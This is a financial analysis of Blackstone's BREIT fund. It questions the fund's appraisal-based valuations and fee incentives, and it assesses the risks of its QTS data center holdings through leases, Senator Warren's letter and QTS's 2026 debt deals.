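BREIT's critics ask how the fund made 8.4% in 2022, when listed property companies lost a quarter of their value, even though it owns similar buildings and has a good deal of debt. If BREIT's NAV was inflated, the investors who stayed lost out, and many of them had asked to leave but been unable to.

BREIT's reported returns are also hard to reconcile with private property prices, which move less than the stock market. Its mid-2026 letter cites an index from the research firm Green Street that puts American commercial property 14% below its April 2022 peak, after a 9% rise from its low in November 2023. This implies that prices fell about 21% from peak to low. With debt at around 45% of property value, a fall of that size would have cut a fund's NAV by more than a third. BREIT reported a gain of about 3%, including distributions, over the 19 months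 from peak to low.

Blackstone attributes BREIT's performance to owning better property than average and preparing for higher interest rates. The year-end letter credits the early purchase of QTS, the concentration in fast-growing southern and western states, and hedging, meaning financial contracts that gained value as rates rose. Each explanation has some merit. The Green Street index includes offices, which did especially badly and which BREIT mostly avoided, and the gains on the hedges were real. BREIT also says recent Blackstone sales show prices rising, though Blackstone chooses what to sell and when.

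BREIT seems to have been slow to mark its property down, since its share price fell by 7% or 8% over 2023 and 2024 while listed property companies were recovering. It can also be slow to mark property up. In the first half of 2026, listed companies gained 17.6% and BREIT gained 5.2%. In the third quarter, BREIT gained 1.9% while listed companies lost about 6%, judging by BREIT's own long-run comparisons. This looks more like a lag than a permanent overstatement of value. The lag still matters to anyone buying or selling shares, and it favours sellers after a quarter in which listed companies fell.

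QTS makes the appraisals harder to check. Apartment blocks and warehouses are sold every week, so appraisers have plenty of recent prices to use. Large data centers are sold far less often, and part of QTS's value lies in buildings it has leased but not finished. BREIT is also relying more on appraisals. The gap between NAV and shareholders' equity under accounting rules widened from $29 billion to $36 billion in the year to September 2026, although some of that is routine depreciation.

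The performance fee gives Blackstone a particular interest in BREIT's annual return. Once the return passes 5%, a "catch-up" gives Blackstone's affiliate all of the additional return until it has its full 12.5% of the total, which happens at about 5.7%. At BREIT's present size, increasing the return from 5% to 5.7% would give Blackstone about $400 million and investors nothing. Under a high-water mark, BREIT must make up earlier losses before Blackstone collects the fee.

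BREIT's 2% return in 2024 was too low for Blackstone to earn a performance fee. Its 8.1% return in 2025 implies a fee of roughly $600 million. Without QTS's estimated gain that year, BREIT would probably have returned less than 5%, and Blackstone would have earned no performance fee.

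## Whether the data center bet is a bubble

When people call data centers a bubble, they could mean any of three things:

- Technology companies won't earn enough from AI to justify what they are spending on it.
- QTS's tenants won't pay their rent.
- QTS's buildings are worth less than Blackstone says.

Any of these can be true without the others. Microsoft could lose money on AI and still pay its rent from the profits of its other businesses. Tenants could also pay everything they owe while the buildings lose value, and that loss should worry QTS's owners more than unpaid rent.

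### How a landlord can lose money with a tenant who pays

A lease fixes the rent for 15 or 20 years, but a building's price also depends on what the building will be worth when the lease ends. For the building in the earlier BREIT calculation, with rent growing 3% a year and BREIT's discount and cap rates from April 2025, a sale at the end of a 15-year lease accounts for 45% of today's value and the rent for 55%. With a 20-year lease, the sale still accounts for 35%.

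If the tenant pays in full for 15 years and then leaves, and the next tenant pays a third less, the building will also sell for a third less. That means it was worth 15% less at the start than the owner thought. If the owner had borrowed 60% of the supposed value, the loss is 37% of the owner's own money.

Values can also fall long before a lease ends, because buyers may start to want a higher return or a local market may have too much space. Some of QTS's older buildings have already lost value. CRE Daily reports that net cash flow at the ten sites behind the $3.46 billion loan rose 23%, apparently over the same period in which their appraised value rose 18%. But the value of the Atlanta site fell 9.5%, nearby Suwanee 14.6%, and Santa Clara, California, 12.9%. Those three sites made up nearly half of the portfolio by value, and the portfolio was 94% leased. A site in Ashburn, Virginia, gained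 63%.

### Blackstone's answer

On the October 2025 call, Budish told Gray that clients often asked how they could know Blackstone's data centers were not in a bubble. According to the Blackstone transcript, Gray pointed to the firm's long leases and its investment-grade tenants, most of which are now companies worth $1 trillion to $4 trillion. He added that the firm's data center leasing pipeline had doubled in one quarter.

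This is a good answer to the worry about unpaid rent. But Budish had also asked how much cap rates matter, and Gray didn't address that, even though the development profit he described to Budish depends heavily on the cap rate.

Gray has since argued that people are worrying about the wrong risk. In January 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that he was more focused on AI disrupting whole industries, as the internet did to the Yellow Pages (Bloomberg, *Blackstone's Gray Sees AI Disrupting Industries as Biggest Risk*, 2026). That risk concerns other companies that Blackstone owns or lends to, rather than data centers.

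In May he told Blackstone clients that five companies would spend $800 billion on AI, and that the danger was underbuilding. He said that power, turbines and memory chips were scarce, political resistance was growing, and demand was rising almost exponentially, so finished data centers would become "incredibly valuable".

Gray's shortage argument applies mainly to what the buildings are worth over the next few years. In July he said he expected the shortage to last "at least in the near term". A 15-year lease that starts in 2027 ends in 2042, and today's lack of turbines will have little effect on what a tenant will pay then.

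On the same July call, Schwarzman said that Blackstone was "mindful of the potential for excessive exuberance" and had chosen its investments carefully, many of them with "meaningful downside protection". He was speaking of Blackstone's AI investments in general, which include shares in AI companies as well as buildings. He also said that the data center business could double over the next few years if the firm completed its planned projects. Bill Katz, an analyst at TD Cowen, agreed "wholeheartedly" that Blackstone was a cheap way to invest in AI, but he was talking about the price of Blackstone's shares, not the value of QTS.

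### The main objections

QTS's newer buildings depend on very few tenants. Its ten older sites have more than 690 tenants, and investment-grade companies pay a little over half of the rent there. By contrast, QTS raised $8.5 billion from bond sales in April and August 2026, and both bond sales finance sites in Georgia where Microsoft is a tenant. Blackstone argues that a few very strong tenants are safer than many weak ones. KBRA (2026) takes a similar view of the 12 finished QTS data centers it rated in July, all leased to investment-grade technology companies.

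That reply is convincing about the rent, except that, according to KBRA, some of the leases let the tenant leave early for a fee that would not always cover the debt tied to the lease. A tenant could therefore leave without breaking its lease and still cause a loss. The reply is less convincing about value, because the hyperscalers are also the most likely customers for an empty building, and they may all cut back at the same time if AI spending disappoints.

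Another risk is that tenants may not renew their leases. At the 12 sites, the leases have an average of 15.2 years left, and tenants can extend them by an average of 13.7 years. KBRA considers extensions likely, partly because every tenant there pays less than the current market rent. But the choice belongs to the tenant, who will have more reason to leave or bargain if rents elsewhere have fallen. KBRA also says that full repayment of the debt relies on extensions, so renewal matters to QTS's lenders as well as its owners.

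Buildings may also become obsolete. The tenant owns the chips, so the landlord's risk is that future computers need a different kind of building, or less space. KBRA says it could lower its rating if new technology greatly reduced demand for data centers. Blackstone can reasonably argue that a site with a power connection is hard to replace, even if the building on it needs work. The older QTS sites give this some support, since several have gained a great deal of value and CRE Daily links the losses at others to oversupply or high costs rather than to age. But those sites mostly predate AI, and no one has seen what a large AI data center is worth at the end of its first lease.

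Concerns about higher interest rates are harder for Blackstone to answer. Chae said in July that higher rates had affected the recovery in commercial property, and Gray responded that the pressure should ease once the war with Iran was over. Long leases give little protection because they fix yearly rent increases in advance, so rents can't rise faster to compensate when buyers require higher returns. By the earlier calculation, a one-point rise in the discount rate would reduce the value of a BREIT data center by about 7%. QTS must also refinance its debts as they fall due. KBRA describes the debt on the 12 sites as mostly interest-only, so QTS will still owe most of the original sum when that debt matures.

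Gray counts scarce power and local opposition in Blackstone's favour because they limit competition. He is probably right about finished buildings, but QTS also owns land for future building. If communities block new projects or power companies can't supply them, that land is worth less and QTS earns less from development. Schwarzman said in July that Blackstone's data center companies were responding with union jobs, cooling systems that use no water, and new power generation.

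### The Senate letter

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Schwarzman on 10 June 2026, mainly about private equity's role in data centers (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Her letter mentioned QTS only once.

Her financial concern is debt. She cited forecasts that technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion on data centers by 2028 but supply only $1.4 trillion of it themselves. She also cited research that companies are ten times more likely to go bankrupt after a leveraged buyout, a purchase made largely with borrowed money that the acquired company then owes. Blackstone's 2021 purchase of QTS was a buyout of this kind, since the funds put in a little over $4 billion of the $10 billion.

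The bankruptcy figure probably overstates the risk at QTS because it covers leveraged buyouts in general. The failures Warren pointed to elsewhere included a fabric retailer and a medical helicopter company. Unlike those two businesses, QTS has trillion-dollar companies as customers on 15-year contracts.

Warren's argument about electricity deserves more weight. Power companies are building plants and transmission lines for data centers and often spread the cost across all their customers. If the AI boom turns out to be a bubble and companies abandon data centers, households could keep paying for equipment that no one needs. QTS's owners would not bear that cost, so valuations of the buildings do not include it. Warren cited a study that found data centers could help raise average US electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030. She also objected that Blackstone had bought a power plant in Virginia,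 where it controls as much as 1,000 megawatts of data center demand, and so could profit both from data centers that add to the power shortage and from selling power during it.

Warren's letter asked for answers by 27 June about the firm's acquisitions, bankruptcies and energy holdings. A senator in the minority cannot compel a company to respond. In his opening remarks on the 23 July call, Schwarzman talked about how data centers affect communities but did not mention the letter.

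### What lenders have charged QTS

QTS arranged about $14 billion of debt in 2026, much of it to replace older loans. The loan terms are a useful check on Blackstone's account because lenders have no stake in a high valuation. But lenders are mainly judging whether they will be repaid, and QTS's owners could lose a lot before lenders lost anything. The table shows the four most informative deals. A spread is the extra interest above a benchmark, usually the yield on US Treasury bonds.

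| | April bond | July loan | August bond | November private sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $4.6 billion | $3.25 billion | $3.9 billion | About $300 million, cut from $800 million |
| Backing | One site in Georgia | 12 finished, leased sites | Part of a campus under construction in Georgia | Not reported |
| Rating | Baa2 (Moody's) | A+ (KBRA) | Investment grade | Not reported |
| Term | 10 years | Not reported | 5 years | 7 years for $100 million, 5 years for $200 million |
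| Price | 5.7%, a spread of 1.375 points | Not reported | 7.228% | Spread of 2.45 points on the $100 million |
| Demand | $12.5 billion at its peak | Enough to enlarge the loan | About $23 billion | Too little at the price offered |

The rest of the total came from a $2.05 billion mortgage-backed loan on three QTS sites in February. CoStar News' *Blackstone secures $2 billion data center CMBS loan* (2026) reports that the loan let the owners take out $419 million in cash. CommercialSearch's *Blackstone's QTS to Secure $870M Refi* describes a further deal of up to $870 million that QTS expected to close on 1 July.

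#### April and July

Investors ordered 2.7 times the amount of QTS's April bond on sale, which allowed QTS to reduce the spread by about a quarter of a point, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Tied Data Center Bond Sale Draws $12.5 Billion Demand* (2026). Some of the money went to payouts and some to replacing loans. The law firm Paul Hastings (2026) calls it the first bond of its kind from a data center project company. It is backed by a single site and is "non-recourse", meaning that if the project fails, bondholders can claim that site but not the rest of QTS. Moody's rated the bond two steps above junk, well below Microsoft's own rating, so it evidently considers the bond riskier than Microsoft's debt despite the Microsoft lease.

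In the July loan, by contrast, all 12 sites secure all of the debt, old and new, which could reach $7.6 billion. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the lenders, says QTS completed a larger loan than first planned. Under KBRA's pessimistic assumptions, income from the sites covers the debt payments 1.13 times on average during the initial leases, a thin margin, and 1.92 times during the extensions.

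The 12 sites have 493.5 megawatts of capacity, so the debt comes to about $15 million a megawatt. Gray's figures from May, $100 billion for six gigawatts, imply a construction cost of nearly $17 million a megawatt, so the debt is about 92% of the cost. If he was counting all the power a site draws, including cooling, the debt is nearer 70% of the cost. Either way, QTS's owners seem to have recovered most of what they spent on these buildings, assuming construction costs were similar to Gray's figures. They have less of their own money to lose, and the lenders carry more of the risk that tenants will not renew.

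#### The August bond

The August bond attracted far more orders than the April one, yet QTS had to pay a much higher yield. Investors ordered about six times the amount on offer, against an average of 3.8 times for investment-grade bonds in 2026, according to 鲍's *科技基建融资代价高昂*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting. QTS enlarged the sale by about $1 billion, but the yield fell only 0.4 percentage points from the initial proposal, to 7.228%. *投资级评级却开出垃圾债收益？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, put average yields at the time at 5.0% to 5.4% for investment-grade corporate bonds and about 7% for B-rated junk bonds.

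A bond can have both high demand and a high yield. This one paid about two percentage points more than others in its broad rating class, and the orders do not show how many investors would have accepted a lower yield. Investors also had reason to order more than they wanted, as BREIT's investors did when they expected to receive only part of the withdrawals they requested.

Construction risk probably explains some of the two-point gap. Simpson Thacher's *QTS Completes Inaugural Construction Rule 144A Notes Offering* (2026) says that this was QTS's first construction bond of this type and that the money would fund part of a campus QTS had not yet built. Investors may also have been tiring of data center debt, as the Chinese news site suggests. General interest rates cannot explain the gap, because they affect all bonds.

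In April 2025 BREIT discounted the income from its data centers at 7.7% a year, only half a percentage point above the yield on the August bonds. Owners are paid after lenders, so they should normally expect a considerably higher return. The comparison is not exact, since BREIT's rate was 16 months older and applied mostly to leased buildings rather than construction sites. But if bond investors keep demanding yields like this for buildings leased to Microsoft, a discount rate close to 7.7% will be hard to defend in valuing QTS.

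#### The November private sale

In November QTS tried to borrow $800 million from a small group of investors and raised about $300 million. The Business Times' *Blackstone's QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026), citing unnamed people with knowledge of the deal, attributes the cut to some investors who thought the yield was too low and others who faced constraints because QTS had already borrowed in this market several times.

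Price seems to matter more than holding limits. The same people said that Blackstone chose a smaller sale over raising the spread and borrowing the full $800 million, which implies that a higher spread would have attracted enough buyers. Holding limits probably made the problem worse by reducing the number of bidders, but they are a weaker explanation alone because QTS's two earlier private sales were small relative to the market. Those sales totaled less than $2.5 billion, while 金融界's *AI融资热潮下的冷信号* (2026), another Chinese report, puts the investment-grade part of this market at slightly over $200 billion in 2025. The limits would matter much more if only a small share of investors in that market buy data center debt.

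Blackstone also had reason to refuse because paying more on this sale would have given investors a reason to ask for more on other Blackstone debt. QTS could easily have afforded an extra half a percentage point on $800 million, which is $4 million a year, but half a point on $14 billion is $70 million a year.

The deals are too different for their spreads to show that lenders have steadily lost confidence. They vary in length, in the agency that rated them, and in whether the buildings are finished. The details of a lease can also affect a bond's rating. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that rating agencies disagree about how to treat the same lease terms, and that some data center bonds are rated lower than their tenants because of structural risks.

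The closest match for the November sale is an earlier private sale, apparently from November 2025. New Project Media's *QTS nets USD 1.7bn private placement with four banks* reports that QTS sold seven-year notes in that sale at a spread of 1.6 percentage points. The spread on the new notes is 2.45 points, which suggests lenders now want a higher return for similar risk, although different buildings may have backed the two sales and spreads may have risen for other borrowers too.

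QTS had planned to use the $800 million to replace five-year bank debt, which can now stay in place. It did not need the money to keep building.
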